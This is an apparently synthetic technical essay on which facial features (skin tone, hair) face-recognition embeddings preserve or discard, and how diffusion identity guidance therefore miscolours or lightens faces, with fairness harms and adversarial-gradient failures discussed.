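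## What face-recognition networks register and what they discard

Other software finds the face in a photograph, straightens it and cuts out a small square, and the face-recognition network turns only that square into an embedding. Some features are lost in these early steps. Others reach the network, but its training does little to preserve them in the embedding. A guidance loss cannot steer either kind well, but only features outside the square get no gradient at all from the network.

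### From photograph to embedding

A detector marks the face and, usually, five landmarks: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Alignment then rotates, shifts and scales the picture so that these points land near fixed positions. In ArcFace's 112 × 112 crop, the eyes are about 35 pixels apart and the mouth is about 20 pixels above the lower edge. This leaves room for the forehead and often some hair, but little or none for the neck. FaceNet, which Florian Schroff and colleagues at Google published in 2015, also uses a tight crop but doesn't rotate the face.

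A pixel outside the crop cannot affect the embedding, so its column in the Jacobian is zero. Guidance can therefore change long hair and the neck only through associations the diffusion model has learned.

However, the crop does not remove all hair. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes how Vítor Albiero and colleagues labelled every pixel in a matcher's input images as face or not face, counting skin, eyes, eyebrows, ears, nose and mouth as face. In MORPH, a research collection of police mugshots, face pixels filled 25 to 45 per cent of the image for most women and 45 to 70 per cent for most men, and hair took up part of the rest.

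To compare two faces, the software computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A similarity above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

### What the training loss rewards

FaceNet learned from triplets, each with a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. Its loss is

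max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.2)

If the squared distance to the same person is 0.6 and the squared distance to the stranger is 0.7, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. If the stranger is at 0.9, the loss is zero, and this triplet does not train the network to use any further features.

ArcFace, published by Jiankang Deng and colleagues in 2019, gives each person in the training set a direction of their own in the embedding space. Write θ_y for the angle between a photograph's embedding and the right person's direction, and θ_j for the angles to everyone else's. With the usual settings, the loss is

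−log [ e^(64·cos(θ_y + 0.5)) / (e^(64·cos(θ_y + 0.5)) + Σ_j e^(64·cos θ_j)) ]

With the extra 0.5 radians (29 degrees), a photograph 40 degrees from its own person's direction counts as if it were 69 degrees away, so the network has to group each person's photographs more tightly than correct classification alone would require.

Both losses penalise differences between the embeddings of two photographs of the same person. Training photographs show each person in different light, through different cameras and at different ages, so the network learns to tolerate these changes. Some training programs also vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images. The public ArcFace code does little more than mirror them, so the network's tolerance must come mostly from variation in the original photographs.

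Face-recognition networks only partly tolerate changes in brightness. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) measured the median brightness of facial skin in mugshots of white and African American women, then ranked same-person pairs within each group by their difference in brightness. With an ArcFace-type network, the 1,000 pairs closest in brightness had a mean similarity 4.2 per cent above the group's overall mean for white women and 1.4 per cent above it for African American women. Pairs with similar brightness may also come from the same camera or session, so brightness alone may explain only part of these increases.

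A camera records only the light that a face reflects, so a dark face in bright light and a lighter face in dim light can produce the same pixel values. A network that learns to ignore lighting will probably ignore some of the difference in skin tone as well.

### How much colour helps to tell people apart

Skin colour in photographs is often a poor clue to identity because it does not vary much more between people than between photographs of one person. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes an African American subject with 150 mugshots. Software rated the skin tone in most of the original pictures between I and III on a scale from I (lightest) to VI because the pictures were overexposed. After the researchers corrected the colours against the grey background, most ratings lay between III and V.

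Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023), in *What's color got to do with it?*, looked for the same problem in photographs from the web. They took ten pictures each of 200 people, averaged the colour of the facial skin, and checked how often the picture with the nearest colour showed the same person. The result was close to chance, about 1 in 200. But the test is demanding, because even if colour divided the 200 people perfectly into a light half and a dark half, and carried no other information, the score would be only about 1 in 100. Average skin colour therefore cannot identify a person, but it may still separate light skin from dark.

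The team then had an ArcFace-type network and a commercial matcher compare pairs of mugshots in colour and again in greyscale. The colour and greyscale similarity scores correlated at about 0.97 for the network and 0.96 for the matcher, and the pattern was the same for white and African American men and women. A 101-layer network trained only on greyscale images averaged 97.48 per cent on five standard tests, against 97.45 per cent for one trained on colour. An 18-layer network did slightly worse without colour, averaging 96.13 per cent against 96.38. When the team cut the first layer of a 50-layer network from 64 filters to one, that filter learned to convert the picture to greyscale, and accuracy hardly changed.

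These results are more informative about hue than about lightness. Greyscale removes the difference between reddish and yellowish skin but keeps lightness, which accounts for most of the difference between light and dark skin. The mugshot comparison also converted both pictures in each pair to greyscale. If losing colour shifts every embedding in the same direction, the similarity within a pair barely changes, even though the embedding of a colour picture may be some distance from that of its greyscale copy. That distance would be more informative for guidance, which compares a fixed reference with a candidate whose colour can vary.

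### Reading skin tone from an embedding

The claim that face recognition ignores skin tone can mean that tone cannot be recovered from an embedding, that changing only the tone does not change the embedding, or that tone does not affect whether two photographs match. The evidence differs for each meaning, and guidance depends most directly on the second.

Skin tone is easy to read from at least some embeddings. Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, trained a small classifier on embeddings of faces from IJB-C, a public test collection with skin-tone labels. They merged its six tones into light, medium and dark, used equal numbers of each, and tested the classifier on people it had not seen in training. With embeddings from Crystalface, a 101-layer recognition network, the classifier was right 89.3 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for guessing. It was less accurate with embeddings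 from ArcFace.

PASS, the method in the title, tries to remove this information with a small network that converts existing embeddings into new ones. It trains the network to keep the embeddings useful for identifying people while preventing any of several classifiers from recovering the protected attribute. No large collection with skin-tone labels was available, so the team trained the tone version on four racial categories instead. Tone remained fairly easy to read from the new embeddings. The classifier's accuracy on Crystalface fell from 89.3 to 83.8 per cent with this version, and to 79.4 per cent with one that also suppressed gender.

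The tone version also narrowed the gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned people in the share of true matches that Crystalface accepted, from 2.7 to 0.7 percentage points at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The overall share fell from 95.1 to 91.4 per cent. Guiding with such converted embeddings would probably make skin tone in the images less faithful, because the conversion removes information that the loss would need.

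A classifier could predict skin tone from an embedding even if the embedding did not contain the colour of the skin itself. Skin tone correlates with ancestry, and so with the shape of the nose, lips and eyes, from which the classifier could infer the tone. In that case, recolouring the skin in a photograph might hardly change the embedding.

### Changing the tone of a face

Testing whether the embedding responds to skin tone requires changing the tone and nothing else. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan came close to this with synthetic faces in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023). They generated six versions of each of 100 starting faces: white, Black and East Asian, each male and female. They then varied pose, lighting, expression and age, formed 48,000 pairs, and had people judge whether each pair showed the same person.

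Embeddings of different people were less similar when the people belonged to different demographic groups, so the embeddings register something about race or gender. This held for all three recognition networks tested, two of which were trained with ArcFace's loss. But the change from a white to a Black version of a face altered facial features as well as skin colour, so facial shape could account for the effect. The networks responded less to lighting and age than to pose and expression, which fits the idea that training discourages sensitivity to light.

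Other work with edited faces has the same difficulty. *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration* (2024) confirmed by measurement that its edits shifted skin tone as intended, but the shift was part of a change of ethnicity.

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, made narrower edits. They found directions in the internal code of StyleGAN3, an image generator, that make skin lighter or darker without changing its hue, and applied them to 30,000 portraits. Lightening the skin reduced the accuracy of Amazon's gender classifier on men from 94.8 to 90.7 per cent, because the classifier labelled more of them as women. The edits sometimes also altered the background or the direction of gaze, although they reduced this problem by comparing edited portraits with unedited ones that had passed through the same generator.

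Those portraits were used to test gender and smile classifiers, not recognition networks. The results show that a face-analysis network can respond to tone, but recognition training might suppress this response. None of these studies measures how far a recognition embedding moves when only tone changes, which is the quantity that matters most for guidance.

### Skin tone and match decisions

Studies of match decisions are more common. Thong and colleagues also ran three recognition networks on 1,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test set.

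| Network | Accuracy, light skin | Accuracy, dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| FaceNet | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Dlib | 94.4% | 93.7% |

All three did slightly worse on dark skin, but the unrounded percentages imply that the test included only 285 dark-skinned pairs. Three more correct answers on those pairs would have nearly closed ArcFace's gap. An older comparison of six skin tones, *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018), was also inconclusive. On one test collection, accuracy generally fell as skin became darker, although the darkest group did better than four of the other five. On another, most groups had similar accuracy.

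In a larger study, *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) tested eight recognition systems, including ArcFace, on 4,991 synthetic people from 18 groups. On passport photographs, results hardly differed between ancestry groups. On simulated security-camera stills and video, false matches were two to three times as common as average among Afro-Caribbean, South Asian and Southeast Asian people, and almost absent among Europeans. The rate for white people was also low in two collections of real faces, at 0.13 and 0.17 times the average.

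Part of the difference on synthetic faces came from the image generator, which made people in some groups look too much alike. With a second generator, the bias was about half as large. Correcting for image quality, gender, age and attributes such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on the similarity of different people only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations. The corrections did not include skin tone, although each synthetic person had a specified tone, so the effect of ancestry may include an effect of tone.

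A high false match rate means that the embeddings of many different people lie close to the reference's embedding. The same guidance loss then constrains the generated face less, and the prior determines more of the result.

K. S. Krishnapriya and colleagues compared African American men only with one another, to separate the effect of skin tone from that of ancestry. They took two samples of pairs of different men, one from the middle of the similarity range and one from just above the threshold that produces 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) describes a version with 500 pairs in each sample. Observers then rated the skin tone in each image. If dark skin made false matches more likely, it should have been more common among the highly similar pairs. The ratings were nearly the same in both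 samples, with ArcFace and with an older network, and correcting the colours did not change this.

This is good evidence that dark skin by itself does not cause false matches. It is weaker evidence that embeddings are insensitive to skin tone, because the researchers only compared how common each tone was in the two samples. They did not report whether two highly similar men tended to have the same tone, which would be closer to the comparison that guidance makes.

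Tests of complete products can't settle the matter either. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people photograph themselves and their identity documents for five commercial services. One service wrongly rejected 15.8 per cent of people overall, but more than 21.3 per cent of those with the darkest skin, a larger gap than chance would explain. The camera, the document check or the test for a live person could have caused the gap as easily as the face matcher.

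### Why readable tone may still fail to steer an image

A classifier can detect skin tone from an embedding even if tone contributes almost nothing to the distance between faces. Suppose an embedding has 512 numbers and length 1, and changing a face from light to dark shifts it by 0.1 along one direction. If all other differences between faces spread embeddings evenly over the 512 directions, the standard deviation along any one direction is 1/√512, or 0.044. The averages of the light and dark groups are then 2.3 standard deviations apart, and a classifier that uses only this direction is right 87 per cent of the time.

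The guidance loss uses every direction of the embedding. For embeddings of length 1, one minus the cosine similarity equals half the squared distance, so the wrong skin tone, which moves the embedding by 0.1, adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the loss, while two strangers with perpendicular embeddings have a loss of 1. Under the assumptions of the earlier example of partial insensitivity, including a prior with 20 per cent dark-skinned faces, λ = 100 raises that share to only 29 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take a λ of about 870, which is too strong to produce realistic images.

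The shift of 0.1 is an assumption, and the conclusion is sensitive to it because the loss grows with the square of the shift. With a shift of 0.5, the wrong tone would add 0.125 to the loss, and λ = 35 would be enough for a share of 95 per cent. The 89.3 per cent accuracy that Dhar and colleagues report is compatible with either shift, since a classifier's accuracy also depends on how much other features vary along the same directions.

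### Hair and the explanation from cropped headshots

*Beyond Identity* (2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from two public face embeddings and succeeded with up to 74. Hairstyle, hair colour and beards were among the easiest, although recognition training might be expected to suppress hair because people change it more easily than their faces. Many people keep the same hair in most of their photographs, which would make it a useful clue. Hair is also correlated with gender, age and ancestry, so a classifier could infer some of it from other features, as with skin tone.

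Dhar and colleagues tested the effect of hair more directly by blanking out everything beyond the outline of the face. This cut the share of true matches that Crystalface accepted from 83.3 to 58.9 per cent at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and from 95.1 to 89.9 per cent at 1 in 1,000. Hair probably does not explain the whole drop, because the blanked area also contained background and the network had not been trained on such images, but the embedding clearly depends on what surrounds the face.

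Hair also matters because it covers other features. When Albiero and colleagues selected images in which men and women showed about the same area of face, then among white and African American subjects, women no longer had more missed matches than men. A hairstyle can affect the embedding by hiding the ears or jaw, even if the network gives no weight to hair colour.

Recognition networks learn from cropped headshots, which explains why they neglect the neck and any hair outside the crop. Cropping at best partly explains any neglect of hair inside the crop, because classifiers can predict hairstyle well from the embeddings. It cannot alone explain a loss of skin colour, because the crop still contains the forehead, cheeks and nose.

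If an embedding gives skin tone little weight, the training loss and the training photographs are more likely causes. A person's skin looks different from one photograph to the next, and both losses discourage features that vary between photographs of the same person. The evidence for this explanation is stronger for hue than for lightness, because the greyscale experiments removed hue but kept lightness.

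The crop could still contribute indirectly. Researchers were able to correct the colours of the mugshots because a standard grey background showed how the light had affected them. A tight crop removes most of the background, so the network has less information to distinguish dark skin from dim light. One could test this by training two networks on the same photographs with the same loss, one with tight crops and one with wide crops, and comparing how far their embeddings move when only the skin tone changes.

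## Which features face-identity guidance copies and which the generator fills in

Face-identity guidance can produce faces that a recognition network matches to the reference photograph. It is much less certain that those faces also have the right skin tone and hair, because the technique's developers measured identity with recognition networks and judged the rest by eye. The most detailed measurements of skin-tone errors come from a related kind of system, generators trained to take a representation of a face as input.

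### What the published scores measure

Bansal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion with both a text prompt and a reference photograph. The face detector MTCNN found the face in the clean-image estimate, and FaceNet turned the crop into an embedding. The guidance loss was the l1 distance between this embedding and the reference's, calculated by summing the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. The prompts described, for example, a person with blonde hair against a space background or a woman made of marble.

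The guided faces had an average similarity of 0.642 to the reference, above the team's threshold of 0.5 for counting two faces as the same person. But guidance made the images match their prompts less well, lowering the CLIP similarity between prompt and image from 0.287 to 0.234, or by 18 per cent. With an object detector as the guidance network it fell by 6 per cent, and with a segmentation network it hardly changed. The team considers all these differences minimal. They write that the facial characteristics were "reproduced almost perfectly" and that the background, material and style also followed the prompt.

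The CLIP score is a single number for the whole image, so it can't show whether the blonde hair, the background or something else got worse. For identity, the paper gives only an average over the whole face task, so we can't tell whether the marble faces passed the threshold. If they did, the identity score tolerates very large changes in skin colour.

FreeDoM, by Yu and colleagues, guides a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, using the Euclidean distance between ArcFace embeddings. They compared FreeDoM numerically with an older method on segmentation maps, sketches and text, with 1,000 images for each, but showed the face-identity results only as pictures. They praise their single-condition results for "rich diversity". In identity guidance, this means that features the loss doesn't constrain vary between images. That helps a user who wants many different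 pictures of a person, but the hair in any one of them may be wrong.

Newer work still uses much the same test. *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) evaluates face guidance with a CelebA-HQ generator, an ArcFace network and 100 test images. The references also come from CelebA-HQ, so they resemble the generator's training images, and the test provides little evidence about faces that are rare in that dataset.

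The paper also measures image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of 26,000 real CelebA-HQ training images. If the sampler lightened the skin of the few dark-skinned people in the test, the FID would barely change, because such faces would make up only a small part of either set.

### How much an identity score leaves open

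An average guided face could have the wrong skin tone and still get a similarity of 0.642, even if FaceNet registers skin tone fairly well. If this is a cosine similarity between embeddings of length 1, the squared distance between the embeddings of the generated face and the reference is 2 × (1 − 0.642) = 0.716. In the earlier example, the wrong skin tone moved an embedding by 0.1, which would account for 0.01 of this squared distance, or 1.4 per cent. Even a shift of 0.5 would account for only 0.25, about a third.

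The similarity score also appears to come from the FaceNet embedding that guided the images. If so, any error that doesn't affect the loss doesn't affect the score either.

*MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) shows how far recognition scores can differ from human judgments of likeness. MYSTIQUE is a film-effects system for identity transfer. It replaces the person in one picture, called the driving image, with a target person, while keeping the original pose, expression, lighting and hair. The researchers tested it on 240 pairs of people and scored each result by its average ArcFace similarity to 24 photographs of the target that none of the methods had received. Real photographs of the targets scored 0.677 on this measure, and photographs of other people 0.011.

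InSwapper, a face-swapping program that takes a recognition embedding as input, scored 0.715, higher than the real photographs. MYSTIQUE scored 0.601. But when people compared results from both systems, they chose MYSTIQUE's as looking more like the target in 98 per cent of 210 trials.

Part of the reason is that InSwapper's results kept most of the driving person's jawline. The team also showed three people, each with a distinctive detail. InSwapper reproduced one person's dimples, but not another's mole or the third's gap between the front teeth. Its ArcFace score was still higher than MYSTIQUE's for all three.

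InSwapper is not a guidance method, but guidance also adjusts an image until it matches a recognition embedding, so guided images can score too high for the same reason. Scoring with a second network may not solve this. The test used an ArcFace network different from the network inside InSwapper, but the two networks' similarity scores correlated at 0.98 on 141 photographs.

The scores can also be too low. GPT-Image, OpenAI's commercial image model, scored only 0.414, yet people judged its results more like the target than MYSTIQUE's in 63 per cent of trials. They also found GPT-Image's results more realistic, and their answers about likeness often matched their answers about realism. Human judgments of overall likeness are therefore an imperfect test too, and neither they nor the scores replace direct measurement of skin tone or hair colour.

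### The observation about cropped headshots

One explanation for wrong skin tones in guided faces is that the recognition network learned from cropped headshots. It is unclear who first reported this or how many images the observation is based on. The papers that introduced Universal Guidance (Bansal and colleagues) and FreeDoM (Yu and colleagues) don't list it among their limitations. Both mention slow generation. The Universal Guidance paper also mentions the need to tune the settings for each guidance network, and the FreeDoM paper mentions poor control of fine structure and conflicts between several conditions. Neither paper measures skin tone or hair colour in its comparisons.

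The explanation claims that guided faces often have the wrong skin tone and that cropping is the cause. The first claim is plausible, but confirming it requires counting mismatches across references with many different skin tones. The second is doubtful because a headshot crop still contains most of the facial skin. A few pictures can't settle either claim, since a generator that samples skin tone partly at random will sometimes produce the right tone and sometimes the wrong one.

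### How the prior fills the gap

If the embedding carries no information about skin tone, the invariance result implies that guided images will often match the reference person's skin tone when that tone is common in the prior, and rarely otherwise.

Under the earlier prior, 20 per cent of faces are dark-skinned and 80 per cent are light-skinned. If a face from the reference's own group is r times as likely to match the reference's embedding as a face from the other group, then in the limit of strong guidance the error rates are 4/(4 + r) for dark-skinned references and 1/(1 + 4r) for light-skinned ones. When r = 1, the embedding carries no information about skin tone.

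| r | Wrong tone, dark-skinned reference | Wrong tone, light-skinned reference | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 67% | 11% | 6 |
| 20 | 17% | 1.2% | 13.5 |

A more informative embedding lowers both groups' error rates and narrows the gap in percentage points, but the ratio between the rates grows, approaching 16 as r increases. A better recognition network could therefore make wrong tones rare overall while concentrating the remaining errors even more heavily on the smaller group. An average error rate would not show this disparity. With r = 2 and references in the same proportions as the prior, the average is 22 per cent, although two thirds of dark-skinned references come out wrong.

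These figures assume the sampler draws faces in proportion to their probability. A method that always returned the most probable face would do worse for the minority. With r below 4, it would return a light-skinned face for every dark-skinned reference.

*FLUID* (2025) reports errors of this kind in practice. FLUID is a training-free method for hiding the identity of a person in a photograph that uses a diffusion model trained on CelebA-HQ. On faces from another dataset, FFHQ, it occasionally shifted the features of minority faces towards a stereotypical white appearance, which the paper calls "whitening". It also gave infants adult features and simplified glasses and jewellery. The paper attributes these errors to the predominance of certain celebrities in the training data and a smoothing effect of the diffusion model's internal representation.

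The errors with infants support the first cause, since a collection of celebrity portraits contains few infants. However, FLUID changes a person's identity on purpose, so some change in facial features is expected. Separating the causes would require repeating the same edits with a generator trained on a more balanced collection.

### PULSE and the pixelated portrait

A public controversy made the influence of the prior widely known. Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp portrait. In June 2020, people on social media found that it turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a portrait of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed the result to the generator's training photographs, which mostly showed white people. Other researchers, including Timnit Gebru, objected that training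 data alone did not explain the harm.

PULSE compared pixels rather than using a recognition network. It searched the outputs of StyleGAN, a face generator, for a portrait that matched the input when shrunk, so the average colour of each small block had to be about right. But even a loss that compares colours directly can leave skin tone undetermined if it doesn't separate skin from light. For example, a light-skinned man in dim light can match a pixelated picture of a dark-skinned man. In such cases, the generator supplied the kind of face that was more common in its training data.

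### Generators trained on identity embeddings

Engineers can also train a generator to take an identity embedding as an input. Arc2Face, for example, builds on Stable Diffusion and uses ArcFace embeddings, which *Arc2Face* (2024) describes as arguably the most widely used representation of identity.

Such a generator can use more of the information in an embedding than guidance can. A feature that barely moves the embedding adds almost nothing to a guidance loss, but the generator can reduce its training error by using any pattern in the embedding that helps predict the image, however small. If a classifier can predict skin tone from the embedding, a generator with enough training images could learn to do so too. A trained generator may therefore preserve skin tone better than guidance with the same recognition network, but this still needs a direct comparison.

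If the embedding doesn't determine a feature, a trained generator also has to fill it in based on its own training images, so the embedding limits the result much as it does in guidance.

*Face2Diffusion for Fast and Editable Face Personalization* (2024) reports that its system sometimes gave people the wrong gender when it used ordinary ArcFace features as input. The developers attribute these errors to features from ArcFace's deepest layer, which they consider too abstract. Average identity similarity, measured with another recognition network, AdaFace, was 0.24 with the ordinary features and 0.31 with the complete method, which combines features from several layers.

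It is less clear that the embedding had lost information about the person's gender. Rombach and colleagues found that FaceNet embeddings respond strongly to gender, and ArcFace embeddings may do so too. The embedding could have contained this information, which was then lost when the system translated the face features into a form that a text-to-image model can use.

The strength of the conditioning also affects colour. *Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (2023) reconstructs faces from recognition embeddings with a trained diffusion model and varies its classifier-free guidance scale, which exaggerates the effect of the embedding. At higher scales, the faces looked more like the original person and had fewer artefacts, but they varied less in expression and background, and their contrast and saturation increased. Skin can therefore change colour as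 the likeness improves, even if the embedding specifies the tone correctly. The paper uses a scale of 2 as a compromise.

### Colour shifts in synthetic face datasets

Generators of this kind also produce training data for recognition networks, because collecting millions of real faces without consent raises legal and ethical problems. Mi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SteerFace*, looked for systematic errors in such datasets. They fitted a three-dimensional face model to every image in the synthetic datasets and in CASIA-WebFace, a collection of real photographs, then averaged the results over each dataset and rendered the "average face". All the synthetic datasets they compared differed from the real one, most visibly in colour tone.

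Mi and colleagues think the problem is that the embedding contains too much information. An embedding of one photograph reflects the person's identity, but also some of the photograph's lighting, expression and texture. The generator learns to use these extra cues during training because they help it reconstruct the image. When the researchers kept the random noise fixed and changed an embedding slightly, an existing generator produced the same person with a noticeably different appearance.

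Their remedy is to make the extra cues unreliable. Each time the generator trains on an image, SteerFace rotates its embedding c by a random angle θ towards a random perpendicular direction c⊥:

ĉ = cos θ · c + sin θ · c⊥

The generator can still use the main direction, which mostly represents identity, but the small deviations from it become noise. With this training, the average generated face was closer to the average real face than in any other synthetic dataset compared. A recognition network trained on the generated images averaged 93.7 per cent accuracy on five standard tests, compared with 91.8 per cent without the rotation and 94.8 per cent when trained on real photographs.

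These results show that the rotation helps, but the proposed cause is probably incomplete. A generator that had correctly learned how often each attribute occurs with each embedding would produce the same average face as its training data, even if it used every extra cue, as long as its input embeddings were distributed as in training. A shift in the average also requires unusual input embeddings, an imperfectly trained generator, or a sampling setting that exaggerates the embedding's effect. Synthetic identities might well have unusual embeddings, since they often come from another generator's images.

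An average over a whole dataset also cannot show whether each person has the right skin tone, because it would stay the same if a generator lightened dark skin and darkened light skin by equal amounts. SteerFace aims for realistic variety, not likeness to a particular person. If the small deviations it turns into noise contain some of the information about a person's skin tone, its images could match the real average better while matching individuals less well.

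Cheng and colleagues found that MYSTIQUE copied too much when it received only one photograph of the target, including features such as glasses or the grey tones of black-and-white film. These features disappeared when it received two more photographs that lacked them. A guidance loss built on a single reference may have the same problem wherever the embedding registers temporary features of the photograph.

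### MYSTIQUE's lighter skin

MYSTIQUE's developers measured skin colour directly and found that the method's results were lighter than the driving image in 88 per cent of the 240 pairs. The average difference was 7.8 in L*, a lightness scale that runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. Results from InSwapper and two other methods were within 1 L* unit of the driving image.

Those methods may have matched the driving image's lightness by keeping the driving person's skin tone instead of reproducing the target's. In a quarter of the pairs, the two people's skin brightness differed by at least 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the lighting stayed the same, copying the target's tone in those pairs alone would have produced an average difference from the driving image of about 7.5 or more across the whole test. InSwapper's average difference was 2.6, so it mostly kept the driving person's tone.

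To compare the results with the targets, the team used the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), a measure of skin colour that combines lightness L* with yellowness b*:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Higher values mean lighter skin. The results were 21 degrees too high for the darkest third of the targets and 7 degrees too high for the lightest third. On a common six-band scale, the light, intermediate and tan bands are 14, 13 and 18 degrees wide, so an error of 21 degrees is larger than any of these three.

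Uniform lightening could explain most of the threefold difference. The team reports that MYSTIQUE raised L* by about the same amount for every skin tone, and the ITA formula turns equal increases in L* into unequal angles. If b* is 15, raising L* by 7.8 from 40 increases the ITA by about 25 degrees, from −34 to −8. The same increase from 70 raises the ITA by about 8.5 degrees, from 53 to 62. These changes are close to the reported errors. The harm to dark-skinned people may still be greater, but anyone comparing groups should report the change in L* as well as the ITA.

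An ordinary recognition blind spot does not explain the overly light skin, because MYSTIQUE represents the target with a modified CLIP network rather than a face recogniser. The team trained this network to reconstruct photographs of people, which rewards accurate colours. Lighting is not the full explanation either, because the skin was also too light when the separate input for the driving image's lighting was switched off. That input adds a different error, because it can transfer part of the driving person's skin tone along with the light. In one example, it darkened a light-skinned target whose tone was right without it.

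Guidance strength contributes to the lightening. MYSTIQUE computes one prediction with its identity, expression and lighting inputs and another without them, then multiplies the difference by 4. On 63 of the pairs, reducing this factor to 2 cut the lightening from 7.6 to 4.0 and lowered the ArcFace score by only 0.014. The effect also depends on which input is strengthened. Tripling the weight of the identity input alone raised the lightening from 7.8 to 8.6, while tripling that of the expression input alone lowered it to 4.8. The expression input comes from the driving image, so it may also carry some of that image's skin tone.

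The text prompts are another possible cause. The main factor also amplifies the difference between a prompt for a photorealistic portrait and a negative prompt against paint, stains, markings and coloured patches on the face. This could favour lighter or more even skin. The team tested the system without the negative prompt, but reported how this affected identity, pose, lighting and expression, not skin lightness.

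### When the right hair is only a good guess

MYSTIQUE also shows how a generator can match a target's feature without copying it. Its identity network receives only the target's face, ears and neck, because the software first blacks out the hair. The hair normally comes from the driving image, but users can have the system generate it. In one example, the system generated white hair for a white-haired target, although it had no information about the target's hair. The generator probably inferred the color from the age of the face.

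When the system generated the hair in this way, the average ArcFace score rose from 0.601 to 0.638, and the FaceNet score rose from 0.647 to 0.706. The generated hair probably resembled the target's more often than the driving person's hair did, but the system also had more freedom to change the outline of the face, which may also have raised the scores. Plausible hair can therefore raise a recognition score, and an evaluator who looks only at typical cases may conclude that guidance copied the hair from the reference. An older person with dyed hair or a young person with grey hair would be a better test, because their hair differs from what the generator would guess.

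A generated face can have the wrong hair because the embedding left out information about it or because the generator drew it badly. *PicturePerfect* (2026) describes a system that replaces a face with the same person's face. Most of its failures involved fine details of the eyes and hair, which the paper attributes to the underlying diffusion model's limited ability to generate such details. Adding a hair network to the guidance loss, as Shi and Fu combine several expert networks, would help mainly when the information is missing.

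### Harm to the people depicted

A generated portrait with the wrong skin tone misrepresents the person it is meant to show. For dark-skinned people, the error is often toward lighter skin, which many societies already treat as more desirable. When a film lightens an actor's skin or an avatar service lightens a customer's, it repeats that preference even though no one chose to. The person may not know the picture exists, in which case they cannot ask for a correction.

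Recognition scores can make the problem harder to notice. A service that accepts every image above an identity threshold will accept lightened faces that score high enough, and its staff may take a high score as evidence that a complaint is unfounded. The consequences are more serious if investigators use such an image to look for someone. Witnesses would look for a person with the wrong skin tone, and someone who resembles the picture could come under suspicion.

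Comparisons between systems can also miss the harm. In the MYSTIQUE study, people chose which of two systems' results looked more like the target. They chose MYSTIQUE about 90 per cent of the time against the eight main competitors, including when the target and the driving person differed in ethnicity and skin brightness. Lightened skin did little to reduce MYSTIQUE's win rate, perhaps because many of the alternatives had kept the driving person's skin. The study did not test whether either result was an acceptable picture of the target, which is what matters to the person shown.

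A more accurate likeness is not always better for the person depicted. Cheng and colleagues point out that systems that reproduce identity more faithfully are also more useful for disinformation and for intimate images made without consent. They intend MYSTIQUE for film and television production, with the agreement of the people it depicts. Those people could also check whether their skin and hair look right, which a recognition score cannot measure.

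## When the loss falls but the picture is wrong

Some guided images are wrong despite a low guidance loss, even though the guidance network detects the requested feature well. The gradient may have lowered the loss by creating patterns that people don't see as the feature, or the sampler may have guided the image too strongly because it only roughly approximates exact guidance. Both failures can look like a blind spot, but their remedies mostly don't help when the network doesn't respond to the feature.

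### Adversarial gradients

The run mentioned near the start, in which the loss fell but the requested bird did not appear, came from a test by Shen and colleagues. They used a ResNet-50 to guide images towards the class "indigo bird" and computed the same loss on 100 real photographs from that class for comparison. Another run with the same target succeeded. Shen and colleagues blame the failure on adversarial gradients.

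The term comes from attacks on classifiers, in which an attacker follows the classifier's gradient to find a change in the pixels that people barely notice but that completely alters its output. Training-free guidance follows the same kind of gradient, so it can produce such changes without anyone intending an attack.

An adversarial gradient is almost the opposite of a blind spot. Let d be a small change to the image and J_f the network's Jacobian. In an adversarial direction, d means nothing to people but J_f · d is large. In a blind spot, d is a change people care about, such as darker skin, but J_f · d is zero or nearly zero. The bird run could fail even if ResNet-50 responds strongly to blue feathers, because the network also responds strongly to patterns that mean nothing to people.

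A classifier can label photographs very well and still guide diffusion poorly, because high accuracy does not guarantee useful gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

### Why training on noise helps

Shen and colleagues explain why classifier guidance suffers less from this problem than training-free guidance. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant of a function, the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input. If this constant is small, a tiny change to the image cannot greatly change the loss.

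Take any loss that stays between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise:

ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σ_t · ε)]

Shen and colleagues prove that the averaged loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most C · √(2/(πσ_t²)). With C = 1, this bound is 1.6 at σ_t = 0.5, 8 at σ_t = 0.1 and 80 at σ_t = 0.01. They also bound how fast the gradient can change. The paper gives this second bound as 2C/σ_t, but the integrals in the proof work out to 2C/σ_t².

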